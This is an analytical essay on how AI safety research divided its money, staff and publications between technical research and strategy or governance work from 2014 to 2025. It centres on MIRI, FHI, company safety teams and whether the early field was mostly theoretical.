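Including 10 to 25 people from CSET raises the non-technical share to 33–56%. The ten known staff include a data scientist and a former judge, who may not have spent all their time on research.

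### Why people and money give different shares

Open Philanthropy put FHI's annual spending in early 2017 at about $1.2 million, which comes to about $110,000 for each of its eleven researchers. Farquhar put the figure for a company researcher at $300,000. Both per-researcher figures include overheads.

If a funder spent $3 million on technical researchers at companies and $3 million on strategy researchers at an institute like FHI, the money would pay for ten technical researchers and 27 strategy researchers. Strategy would then account for 50% of the spending but 73% of the researchers.

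More generally, let m be strategy's share of the money, and let r be the cost of a technical researcher divided by the cost of a strategy researcher. Strategy's share of the researchers is then

rm / (rm + 1 − m).

In this example, r is about 2.7, so if strategy received a fifth of the money, it would have 40% of the researchers. If the two kinds of researcher cost the same, r would be 1 and strategy's share of the researchers would equal its share of the money.

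The difference in cost depends on the employer rather than the subject. FHI's technical researchers presumably cost about as much as its strategists, and a policy researcher at OpenAI could cost as much as an engineer there. MIRI, a nonprofit, was also expensive. Its 2016 budget of $1.75 million comes to $250,000 for each of its seven research fellows, more than twice FHI's figure. That budget covered all of MIRI's spending, so the figure does not mean that MIRI paid high salaries.

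Strategy received 24% of the spending in Farquhar's figures for 2016, excluding ethics, outreach and rationality training. Its share would have been 29% if company researchers had cost $110,000 each, and 36% if MIRI had also spent $110,000 per research fellow. MIRI's costs therefore lowered strategy's share by at least as much as company pay did.

The next table compares money and people for the same groups. It divides FHI between technical and other work in the same way as before, and it excludes CSET.

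| Year | Non-technical share of spending | Non-technical share of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 27% | 38–44% |
| 2016 | 18% | 32–36% |
| 2019 | 11–19% | 25–41% |

Part of the difference in 2014 and 2019 comes from the method, because some of those headcounts are budgets divided by an assumed cost per person. The comparison for 2016 is better evidence, since nearly all its headcounts come from Farquhar or FHI. But most of DeepMind's safety researchers arrived at the very end of 2016, so they count fully as staff even though they can have cost DeepMind little that year. Leaving them out would make the non-technical share of researchers even higher.

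As Farquhar warned in the AI Impacts post, researchers who moved from non-profits to companies may have raised the field's spending more than its output. For example, if five technical researchers who each cost a non-profit $30,000 moved to companies at $300,000, technical spending would rise by $1.35 million. Strategy's share of 2016 spending would fall from 24% to 20%, even though the number of people in each area stayed the same.

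Conversely, Farquhar calls it "conceivable" that a researcher could be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere, but gives no evidence for a figure that high. If so, spending would be a better measure than headcount of what the field could achieve, and headcount would exaggerate the contribution of strategy. Better access to engineers and computing power could plausibly help researchers with experiments, but it would help much less with mathematical proofs.

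### Growth since 2019

Estimates for 2022 put the field at about 400 people, between two-thirds and three-quarters of them in technical research. The methods disagreed about the split, however. One analyst made three estimates for that year:

| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Non-technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff listed in the AI Watch database | 196 | 151 | 44% |
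| An earlier estimate that included related academic work | 580 | 100 | 15% |
| A list of organisations with estimated staff | 267 | 81 | 23% |

The estimate that included academics gave a low non-technical share because it counted hundreds of computer scientists whose research was relevant to safety. The figures for 2014–2019 also depend on which university research is considered relevant, and a broader definition would add many more technical researchers than strategists.

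By 2025, technical research had about 600 FTEs and non-technical work about 500, according to an updated version of the list of organisations. The non-technical share had therefore risen to about 45%, or about 40% without the 79 people counted at advocacy groups, who fall outside non-technical work as defined here.

The 2025 figures are rough. They come mostly from websites and professional profiles, and they cover organisations, so they exclude academics who work on safety outside safety groups. They also include 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, although a member of the centre suggested perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most advanced AI.

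Company teams remained small. The list shows 85 technical safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined, including 30 at DeepMind, although one reader thought DeepMind had more than 40. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Much of the non-technical growth came from governments, which had no comparable teams in 2019. The European AI Office had an estimated 50 people, and the UK AI Security Institute had 25 working on governance, as well as 50 technical staff. GovAI, by then independent of Oxford, had an estimated 40 staff, more than the total number of non-technical researchers in the table for 2019.

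## What counts of papers and events show

In 2019, non-technical work accounted for 25–41% of the field's researchers but only 11–19% of its spending. Paper counts can help show which measure is closer to the balance of research. They mostly match the staff numbers, and their gap with spending comes largely from one organisation, MIRI.

### The Riedel and Deibel database

Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) lists research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They built it partly to help donors judge organisations by their output. Its most complete part covers about 360 formal works from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with at least some focus on safety, including MIRI, FHI, DeepMind, OpenAI and CSET. Formal works include journal articles, conference papers, preprints, theses, books and institutional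 reports.

Riedel and Deibel classify each work as either "technical safety" or "meta safety". Technical safety concerns the design and understanding of AI systems. Meta safety covers planning, forecasting, governance, deployment strategy and policy, so it is nearly the same as non-technical work.

The 17 organisations produced 73 technical works in 2019 and 50 in 2020. The other 237 or so works are either meta works from any of the five years or technical works from 2016 to 2018. The meta share therefore depends on how many technical works the organisations published in those three years.

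| Average technical works per year, 2016–2018 | Meta works, 2016–2020 | Meta share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 147 | 41% |
| 40 | 117 | 33% |
| 50 | 87 | 24% |
| 60 | 57 | 16% |

The average estimated from staff numbers is 35–44 technical works a year. The field had 14–17 technical researchers at the end of 2016 and 43–66 at the end of 2019, not counting most university researchers. If output per researcher stayed the same, the organisations published 15–29 technical works in 2016. Steady growth from there to 73 in 2019 gives the estimated average, and meta works would then be 29–37% of the total.

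Technical output fell in 2020 but meta output did not, so including 2020 may overstate the meta share for earlier years. If between a fifth and two-fifths of all the meta works date from 2020, the meta share for 2016–2019 is roughly 24–37%. Most of that range is above non-technical work's share of spending.

Riedel and Deibel could not explain the 2020 drop in technical works, so they advised against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data. Most of the missing works were conference papers, which might suggest that the pandemic was the cause, although meta conference papers increased. Organisations may also have been slow to report recent work, but that should have affected technical and meta counts alike. The drop is much smaller, from 92 works to 82, when technical research from outside the 17 organisations is included.

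### Rules that change the share

Decision theory counts as technical in the database. Riedel and Deibel class philosophy as technical if it bears directly on how to design an AI system, and as meta if it bears on how to deploy one. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which MIRI's Nate Soares wrote with Ben Levinstein for a philosophy journal, is about how an agent should choose when someone else can predict its choice. It therefore counts as technical, as an experiment with a neural network would. Moving ten works like this to the meta class would raise the five-year meta share by about three percentage points.

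The same paper was available by 2017, but the database lists it under 2020, when the journal published it. The count for any given year can therefore shrink as that year's preprints appear in journals.

Riedel and Deibel also require that a work be motivated by concern about transformative AI, and they exclude anything that researchers would probably have written without that concern. Applied strictly, this test would remove many of CSET's reports on security policy, so including CSET among the 17 organisations might not raise the meta share much.

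The test is hard to apply to machine learning. One reader pointed out that the database included a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors at DeepMind, but not another by Hendrycks from that year with four times as many citations. The reader thought most of the listed papers from DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI would fail a strict test of motive. Riedel agreed that much of DeepMind's work on similar topics should probably be removed, and said neither compiler had the technical expertise to judge which papers were important.

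Removing those papers would raise the meta share. Suppose the organisations produced 30 meta works in 2019, or 29% of that year's total. If a quarter of the technical works failed the test, the meta share would rise to 35%.

Riedel and Deibel left blog posts out of their analysis because they had collected them too haphazardly. Adding posts raises the number of technical works from 92 to 125 in 2019 and from 82 to 161 in 2020, although a typical post contains less research than a typical paper. Of the database's 358 web items, 106 come from the AI Alignment Forum, which is mainly for technical research, and only 17 come from the Effective Altruism Forum, which has more on strategy. Including posts would therefore probably lower the meta share.

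AI Impacts is an exception because it published much of its forecasting research on a blog and a wiki. The database includes only the group's featured articles. In the example with 30 meta works, counting ten more AI Impacts pages would raise the meta share from 29% to 35%.

MIRI's decision to keep most of its research private from late 2018 makes the meta share look higher. Its only formal works listed under 2020 are ones it first released years earlier. For 2019, the database lists 1.5–2.2 technical works per technical researcher outside MIRI. If MIRI's 10–18 researchers had published at that rate, they would have added 15–40 works and lowered the meta share in the example from 29% to 21–25%. The true effect was probably smaller, since mathematicians tend to publish less than machine-learning researchers.

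Policy reports rarely appear at machine-learning conferences, so counting only conference papers would exclude nearly all non-technical work and be almost no help in measuring the balance between technical and non-technical work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) counts papers accepted at these conferences and finds nine about safety in 2019, five of which had links to a known safety organisation or funder. Riedel and Deibel list 92 technical works for the same year.

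### Output, money and staff at four groups

The donor review for 2019 allows a more direct comparison, because it describes organisations' research as well as their budgets. It discusses 16 works of research on AI or macrostrategy from four of the groups. The count leaves out Stuart Russell's book for general readers and two GCRI papers that were not about AI. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and those for FHI and GCRI exclude work on other subjects.

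| Group | Technical works | Non-technical works | Spending in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 3 | 5 | 1.6–3.1 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 2 | 0 | 6.0 |
| GCRI | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |

FHI's technical works include Ryan Carey's tests of quantilization, a method that limits how hard a system pursues an imperfect goal. Its non-technical works include Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model of existential risk, in which people spend more on safety as they grow richer. In some versions, faster growth makes humanity safer because it shortens the dangerous period. Another non-technical work, by Cullen O'Keefe, examines how the law lets people escape or change a contract when circumstances change drastically, which matters for any agreement about AI that is meant to last.

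Five of FHI's eight works (63%) are non-technical, almost the same as the strategy group's 64% share of FHI's researchers in early 2017. Eight is a small number, and Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* could count as technical or non-technical.

The next table gives the non-technical share for the four groups together. The lower figures for works treat Drexler's report as technical.

| Measure for 2019 | All four groups | Without MIRI |
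|---|---|---|
| Works | 31–38% | 36–43% |
| Researchers | 26–41% | 39–52% |
| Spending | 11–20% | 29–44% |

With MIRI included, the share of works matches the share of researchers and is well above the share of spending. Without MIRI, it also matches the share of spending. MIRI spent more than the other three groups combined but led only two of the 16 works. One of the two, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, also had authors from FHI and OpenAI. It discusses how a trained system might itself become an optimiser with its own goals.

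Because MIRI was secretive, its two works do not show that it did little research in 2019. Neither measure is a good guide to the balance of research when the largest non-profit published so little relative to its spending.

The review covers only the most relevant papers from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which published many more. It also leaves out at least three GovAI studies from 2019: the survey of Americans, Jade Leung's thesis and the paper on export controls. Adding those three would raise the non-technical share of works to 47%, while adding more of the Center's papers would lower it.

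Riedel and Deibel's data also support counting part of FHI's main budget as technical, which Farquhar did not do. Riedel and Deibel list FHI among the largest contributors to technical safety research, along with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind and OpenAI. Their database may overstate FHI's role, because it links a work to every organisation that employed an author or funded the research, and FHI often worked with others.

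### Events in the 2026 dataset

The 2026 dataset of the field's history, used above for its grant totals, seems to show a much larger change than the spending or staff figures. It lists 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, such as foundings, publications, grants and laws, and groups them by subject. The share of events under "foundations and strategy" falls from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while "technical safety" rises to about 60%. The compiler interprets this as a move from philosophy to empirical work.

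However, "foundations and strategy" combines macrostrategy and forecasting, which are non-technical, with agent foundations and value learning, which are technical. Governance is in a separate category with field-building and disclosure norms. If researchers at FHI moved from macrostrategy to governance, the share of "foundations and strategy" would fall even though they would still be doing non-technical work. It would also fall if MIRI's theorists took up experiments.

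The early share is also based on very few events. The dataset has only nine for 2005–2013, and the 67% is six of those nine. Four of the six appear to be the foundings of FHI, GCRI, CSER and the Foundational Research Institute, which all worked on macrostrategy. The other two appear to be MIRI's start on AI risk in 2005 and its turn to mathematical research in 2013.

For 2024–2026, the dataset has 82 events other than grants and investments, and 26 of them concern governance. The trend is very different if the group containing macrostrategy and forecasting includes governance but excludes agent foundations and value learning.

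| Category | 2005–2013 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and strategy | 67% | 6% |
| Macrostrategy, forecasting and governance | 44% | 32–38% |

The later range depends on how much of the remaining 6% is non-technical. Most of the apparent collapse therefore comes from the categories used. A fall from 44% to somewhere in the thirties means little when the 44% represents only four events.

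Even the regrouped shares do not measure research. Every event before 2013 is the founding of an organisation, while many later governance events are summits, laws and company commitments. The European Union's AI Act and the founding of FHI each count as one event. The compiler also warns that event counts reflect how much someone recorded rather than how much happened. Recent years received much closer attention, according to the compiler, who recommends money and publications as better guides to real activity.

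Between 2013 and 2016, 10 of 27 events (37%) concerned macrostrategy. This is close to the non-technical share of researchers at the time, but the count gives an institute's founding the same weight as a single paper, so the match is probably a coincidence.

The dataset also compares grants with the number of preprints on each subject from 2015 to 2026. Governance and agent foundations both received more money per preprint than the average subject. For governance, the reverse was true at the four groups in 2019, where non-technical work had a larger share of output than of spending. CSET's $55 million grant explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that policy researchers often publish reports on their own institutions' websites, and a search of preprints would miss those reports.

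## Whether counting strategy work makes the field look less theoretical

Farquhar's spreadsheet is detailed enough to show how much including strategy work changes the shares of theory and experiments, whether or not strategy counts as theory.

### Theory's share of spending

The spreadsheet does not separate theoretical research from experiments, so the simplest approach is to treat MIRI's spending as theory. Farquhar's post for AI Impacts describes MIRI's agenda as having "placed little emphasis on deep learning", meaning the training of large neural networks. MIRI's two technical lines in the spreadsheet, one for its main budget and one for a small grant from the Future of Life Institute, total $0.95 million in 2014, $1.65 million in 2015, $1.84 million in 2016 and a forecast $2.08 million in 2017.

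In 2016, MIRI spent $1.84 million, which was 39% of the $4.66 million spent on technical research and 28% of the field's whole budget of $6.56 million. If strategy work also counts as theory, adding its $1.50 million to MIRI's spending raises the theoretical share of the whole budget to 51%.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's share of technical spending | 100% | 70% | 39% | 37% |
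| MIRI's share of all spending | 54% | 50% | 28% | 23% |
| MIRI and strategy together, share of all spending | 100% | 79% | 51% | 46% |

If "mostly theory" means more than half of the money, the description is true of 2014 and 2015, though only just in 2015, and false of 2016 and 2017. This holds for both of the first two rows. Some critics go further and describe the early field as almost entirely theoretical, which fits technical research in 2014 but no later year.

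Over the three years before the forecast, 2014 to 2016, MIRI received 56% of technical spending but only 38% of all spending, so whether the field was mostly theory in that period does depend on whether strategy work is counted.

Theory's share fell mainly because other technical research grew. MIRI's spending nearly doubled between 2014 and 2016, but its share of technical spending dropped by 61 percentage points as companies and universities entered the field. Including strategy and the other non-technical categories lowers MIRI's 2016 share by another 11 points, about two of them from ethics, outreach and rationality training.

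### The ratio of theory to experiments

Counting strategy work doesn't change the ratio of spending on theory to spending on experiments. It increases the field's total spending, which reduces theory's and experiments' shares of that total by the same proportion.

Farquhar labelled four lines "Technical Deep RL" (deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks): the teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain and, from 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The table compares their spending with MIRI's, in millions of dollars.

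| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 1.65 | 2.60 |
| Theory per dollar of experiments | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

In 2014 only MIRI and FHI had any spending, so there were no experiments to compare with. In 2015 MIRI spent more than twice as much as the four teams, and by 2016 the two sides were close to equal. The complaint that the field neglected experiments therefore has much more support from the first half of the period than from the years after 2015.

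Including the rest of the budget makes the complaint look stronger, because it lowers the share spent on experiments as well as the share spent on theory. Deep reinforcement learning received 35% of technical spending in 2016 but only 25% of all spending, about the same share as strategy.

### How well MIRI stands in for theory

In July 2016, MIRI announced a second research agenda, on the safety of advanced machine-learning systems. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) lists eight research problems. One is how to build a system that detects when its training examples leave the right answer unclear and alerts its users.

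The agenda was about machine learning but still used theoretical methods. Within about a year, the researcher who led it concluded that progress had been slow, partly because the problems did not suit a purely theoretical approach. The researcher had mostly worked on other things during that time.

MIRI's scores for its own progress suggest the same. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, rates progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). The area that includes logical uncertainty, which is about how to reason before working out everything that follows from what one knows, scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016. MIRI put most of the work from its machine-learning agenda under error tolerance, which scored 1 in both years, and value specification, which scored 1 and then 2. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) describes MIRI's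 recent research as heavily focused on decision theory.

Treating all of MIRI's spending as theory is therefore reasonable up to 2016. It is riskier for 2017, when MIRI began hiring software engineers to build and test ideas related to machine learning, and planned to keep some exploratory research private. MIRI also expected to spend about $2.25 million that year, and using that figure instead of the $2 million in Farquhar's forecast raises MIRI's forecast share of technical spending from 37% to 39%.

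Theory at universities is a larger gap. Apart from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the spreadsheet has 20 lines for technical research at universities and small institutes, all grants from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round. The Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* has abstracts for most of these projects and lists publications. The table sorts the projects by their proposed work, which involves some guesswork.

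| Main method | Projects | Spending in 2016 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or conceptual analysis | 7 | 0.35 |
| Training or testing learning systems | 8 | 0.45 |
| Both, or unclear | 5 | 0.36 |

A project at Georgia Tech studied how to predict when a deep network's answer will be wrong, and one at Melbourne built tools to find weaknesses in learning systems that an attacker could exploit. Both are experiments with machine learning, but neither is labeled deep reinforcement learning. A Berkeley project included both a mathematical framework for aligning a machine's values and experiments on alignment methods, so it belongs in the last row.

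The round also funded both sides of the dispute about theory. A Cambridge project aimed to implement agents that use proofs to decide whether to modify themselves. IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, argued in its proposal that such proofs depend on unrealistic assumptions about the world, and that researchers should instead test a machine's changes to itself against experience. Critics later said much the same about MIRI.

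Adding the university projects raises theory to 47–55% of technical spending in 2016 and 33–39% of all spending, depending on how one classifies the five mixed projects. Counting strategy work makes a bigger difference under this broader definition, lowering theory's share from about half to just over a third.

But most of this university theory was unlike the work that critics objected to. One Stanford project, for example, aimed to prove that software for calculating probabilities works correctly, which is theory about programs that people already use. Only the Cambridge project on self-modifying agents, at about $0.01 million in 2016, closely resembles MIRI's work. MIRI's budget is therefore a good measure of research on idealised agents, but not of theory in general.

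The deep reinforcement learning label is also imperfect because some people on those teams did theory. Farquhar based DeepMind's figure loosely on "LO and 3 new hires", where LO is presumably Laurent Orseau, who wrote the largely mathematical *Safely Interruptible Agents* with FHI's Stuart Armstrong. The Center for Human-Compatible AI grew out of Stuart Russell's research at Berkeley, much of which used game theory. The next table recalculates the ratio of theory to experiments with one change at a time.

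| Change | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Other university projects sorted by method | 2.4 | 0.9–1.2 | 0.7–0.9 |
| One DeepMind researcher counts as a theorist | 4.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| The Center for Human-Compatible AI counts as theory | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| DeepMind's 2016 spending stays at its 2015 level | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Combining every change that favours theory gives a theory-to-experiment ratio of 2.5 in 2016 and 1.6 in 2017. The forecast that experiments would overtake theory in 2017 is fragile because it depends on the Center for Human-Compatible AI spending $0.5 million in its first full year and spending it on experiments. The 2015 result is safer because theory was well ahead under every assumption, and counting one theorist at DeepMind would raise the ratio to almost five to one.

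### Which total to use

The argument for counting the whole budget is that a field's priorities are whatever it chooses to pay for. Farquhar defended the measure in the AI Impacts post, writing that spending gives "some sense of how the AI Safety community is prioritising". Similarly, the Future of Life Institute's interview with Cotton-Barratt treats technical and strategic work as two domains of one field that must make trade-offs because money and researchers are scarce.

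Donors had to choose between technical research and strategy work. According to Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute invited proposals in 2015 for both research projects and centres that would study policy and forecasting, and funded them from the same pool. Someone who gave $1 million to FHI had decided not to give it to MIRI or to a machine-learning laboratory. A description of the field that leaves out that $1 million omits work its members thought worth funding.

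However, the complaint about neglect concerns how technical researchers chose to work. A mathematician at MIRI could have learned to train neural networks, as several people with similar backgrounds did, but a political scientist at Yale was never going to. Including the political scientist's salary lowers theory's share of total spending but doesn't change how the mathematician worked.

If CSET, then a new think tank, spent $5 million in 2019, including it would make theory a noticeably smaller share of the field's spending that year, even though the amount of experimental work would be the same.

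In a post for AI Impacts, Farquhar considered the balance within technical research separately from the balance between technical research and everything else. Under technical research, Farquhar noted that MIRI's agenda was still the largest coherent project and asked for more senior researchers to take up *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and other agendas, "for the sake of diversity of approach". Under strategy, Farquhar warned that non-technical funding had not kept up with the field, which can be true even if technical research also needed more diversity.

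Anyone using a wider total also has to decide how much to include. According to a reader's summary, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* describes the effective altruism community's safety work as smaller than that of a single academic subfield. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a review of peer-reviewed safety papers up to November 2023, in which most work was pragmatic and very little dealt explicitly with extinction. Including all of this work would make theory a tiny part of AI safety in any year, but the complaints about MIRI were not about safety engineers.

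Counting all machine-learning research in the total even reverses the charge of neglect, making theory about idealised agents the neglected subject. In a comment on *What just happened?*, one reader argues that only MIRI and a few academics have come close to seriously attempting a theory of intelligence like those in physics, and contrasts this with the effort put into deep learning. Another commenter, who contributed to the theory of idealised agents early on, calls it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems that companies are building. Changing the total can't settle their disagreement about the theory's value.

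The better total depends on whether the claim is about technical research or the whole field. Evidence that technical research was mostly theoretical is not enough to show that the whole field was.

### Whether strategy is a kind of theory

In the whole-budget figures, strategy counts as neither theory nor experiment. Some of it was clearly not theory. AI Impacts compared brains with supercomputers using a benchmark that measures how fast a computer can follow links through a large network of data. Its 2016 survey gathered facts that nobody could have worked out by reflection. AI Impacts reports that nearly half of the machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted more safety research, while 11% thought the field already gave safety too much priority.

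Other strategy projects were as theoretical as anything at MIRI. The Cornell project used computational complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computing a problem requires, to study how quickly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. A Stanford project studied how best to set taxes and subsidies over time as an economy became fully automated. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute drew fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of events that could lead to a disaster, for the development of superintelligence.

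Only three of the ten strategy lines for 2016 were meant to rely substantially on data or simulation: AI Impacts, Cotton-Barratt's model of research priorities and Michigan's simulations of automated traders. They cost $0.13 million, or 9% of strategy spending. The real share was probably higher because FHI's budget also paid for some of the work on the survey. Two of the ten works that GovAI highlighted for 2018 used data their authors had collected, which suggests a share of about a fifth.

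Theory and strategy together made up 51% of the field's budget in 2016. If a fifth of strategy spending was for work based on data, excluding it lowers that share to 46%. The field was therefore "mostly theory" in this loose sense only if nearly all strategy work was conceptual. Reclassifying the Michigan project alone, at $0.07 million, takes the share below half. In 2015, the share stays above 70% with either adjustment.

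Whether macrostrategy counts as theory depends on what the objection to theory is. If the objection is that researchers reasoned at length about machines that did not exist, with no result that could prove them wrong, then it applies to macrostrategy at least as well as to decision theory. Cotton-Barratt accepted a version of this objection in the interview with the Future of Life Institute, saying that work on long-term scenarios "might turn out to be completely confused".

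But critics usually mean, more narrowly, that MIRI did mathematics when it could have tested ideas on real systems. Researchers can train a network to see whether it pursues the wrong goal, but Bostrom had no comparable way to test how governments behave when superintelligence is near. The closest substitutes are historical cases and surveys, and strategy researchers used both. Strategy therefore fits better as a third category than as part of theory, and the 51% and 46% in the last row of the first table are best read as upper limits.

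Strategy work that uses data also cannot address the complaint about experiments. A survey of machine-learning researchers, for example, is empirical, but it does not test whether a training method works.

### Whether strategy money displaced experiments

Strategy could still be relevant to the complaint if money spent on it would otherwise have paid for experiments. If that happened, it was most likely in the 2015 grants round. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 applicants asked for a total of about $100 million, and that the Future of Life Institute invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. The institute had planned to award $6 million. Open Philanthropy followed the selection closely and thought that subjects such as deep learning were "somewhat under-represented" among the winners.

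The $1.5 million for the strategy centre at Oxford and Cambridge would have paid for fifteen projects at $100,000 each. If the centre's $0.5 million for 2016 had all gone to experiments instead, the ratio of theory to experiments that year would have been 0.9 rather than 1.1. The centre could not have displaced more experimental work than this, and it probably displaced much less, since the university projects that won money included nearly as much theory as experiment.

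Open Philanthropy's contribution let the institute fund every proposal the panel considered strongest, so the projects that lost out to the centre were weaker. Open Philanthropy gave a different explanation for the lack of deep learning. The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because a small grant did not justify writing a long proposal. Funding the centre may have added to this pressure by leaving less money for other grants. But applicants had requested $100 million, so the institute would have had to be frugal anyway.

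Outside that round, technical and strategy work mostly had different funders. Google, through DeepMind and Google Brain, paid $1.15 million of the $1.65 million that Farquhar lists for deep reinforcement learning in 2016. It would presumably have paid the same if FHI had never existed.

MIRI was the obvious alternative for a donor who had decided against funding strategy work, and it would have spent the money on theory or saved it. MIRI missed its first fundraising target in 2016 but raised $2.29 million by the end of the year, more than its $1.75 million budget. Strategy grants may therefore have held back theory more than they held back experiments.

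Many organisations also lacked people more than money. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a survey of leaders at 17 organisations, including MIRI, FHI and AI Impacts. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated how much a lack of talent limited their organisations at 2.5, and a lack of funding at 1.2. On average, weighted by organisation size, they thought that doubling their funding over three years would let them do 28% more good, and that doubling their pool of applicants would let them do 49% more.

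The survey is only indirect evidence about AI safety. It included global poverty and animal welfare charities, and it left out the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the companies, which ran most of the experiments. 80,000 Hours added a warning in 2019 that the term "talent gaps" had caused confusion, and that it was more useful to ask which skills were scarce. By that standard, both technical research and strategy were short of people. When leaders named the skills that their own organisation and the wider community needed, government and policy experts scored 29 and machine-learning experts 23.

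Money limited strategy work even less. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, an essay by someone at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), argues that much policy work had to wait until researchers had answered basic strategic questions, so even very talented people would struggle to contribute directly. In mid-2017, FHI responded to Farquhar's finding of slow growth by pointing to a careers guide by Miles Brundage, which was meant to bring more people into AI strategy. If strategy groups could not use everyone who wanted to join, they probably drew few people away from machine learning.

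Some people split their time between strategy work and experiments. Owain Evans worked on the survey of machine-learning researchers while leading experiments at FHI, which left him less time for each. Too few people did this to explain a shortage of experiments across the field.

Strategy research could also have encouraged experiments. According to the abstract for Cotton-Barratt's project in the Future of Life Institute's list, direct work on safety is the better investment if human-level AI will arrive soon, while theory and building the field matter more if it is distant. If so, a convincing forecast of early arrival would be a reason to move money from theory to experiments.

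MIRI changed in this way in 2017. Its senior staff had come to expect general AI sooner, and so gave more weight to the possibility that it would resemble existing machine-learning systems. They mostly cited events that anyone in the field could see, such as AlphaGo's victories at Go and growing investment in AI, and did not cite the work of strategy groups. Forecasts may have influenced them in other ways, but their statement provides no evidence of this.

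### The shares in 2018 and 2019

The table uses the 2018 and 2019 budgets to extend the comparison, and adds 10 to 20 company researchers at Farquhar's figure of $300,000 each. It leaves out CSET and most university research.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's share of technical spending | 30–41% | 38–48% |
| MIRI's share of all spending | 25–35% | 32–41% |
| MIRI and non-technical work together, share of all spending | 39–52% | 45–57% |

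In both years, as in 2016 and 2017, MIRI received less than half of the money, whether or not strategy work is counted. Counting non-technical work lowers its share by five to seven percentage points. Uncertainty about how many safety researchers the companies employed has a larger effect, of about ten points.

MIRI's share rose in 2019 as its budget grew. The ratio of theory to experiments, calculated by comparing MIRI with the companies and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, also rose, from 0.5–0.8 in 2018 to 0.8–1.2 in 2019. At face value, the field became more theoretical in the last year of the period.

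That is doubtful, because MIRI's budget was by then a much worse proxy for spending on theory. MIRI had been recruiting engineers since 2017, and most of its new research was private. If half of its 2019 budget paid for engineering and experiments, the ratio falls to 0.3–0.4 and theory's share of technical spending falls to 19–24%. No public record shows the actual fraction.

The result is very different without the companies. MIRI accounts for about 60% of technical spending in both years and 43% to 52% of all spending. Someone who knew the field mainly through its non-profits and university groups could reasonably have thought it mostly theoretical as late as 2019, and counting strategy spending would have done little to correct that impression.

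Including CSET has a large effect, but the direction depends on whether policy reports count as theory. If CSET spent $5 million in 2019, MIRI's share of all spending falls to between 25% and 31%. If non-technical work also counts as theory, the combined share rises to between 59% and 66%. Neither calculation changes the ratio of theory to experiments.
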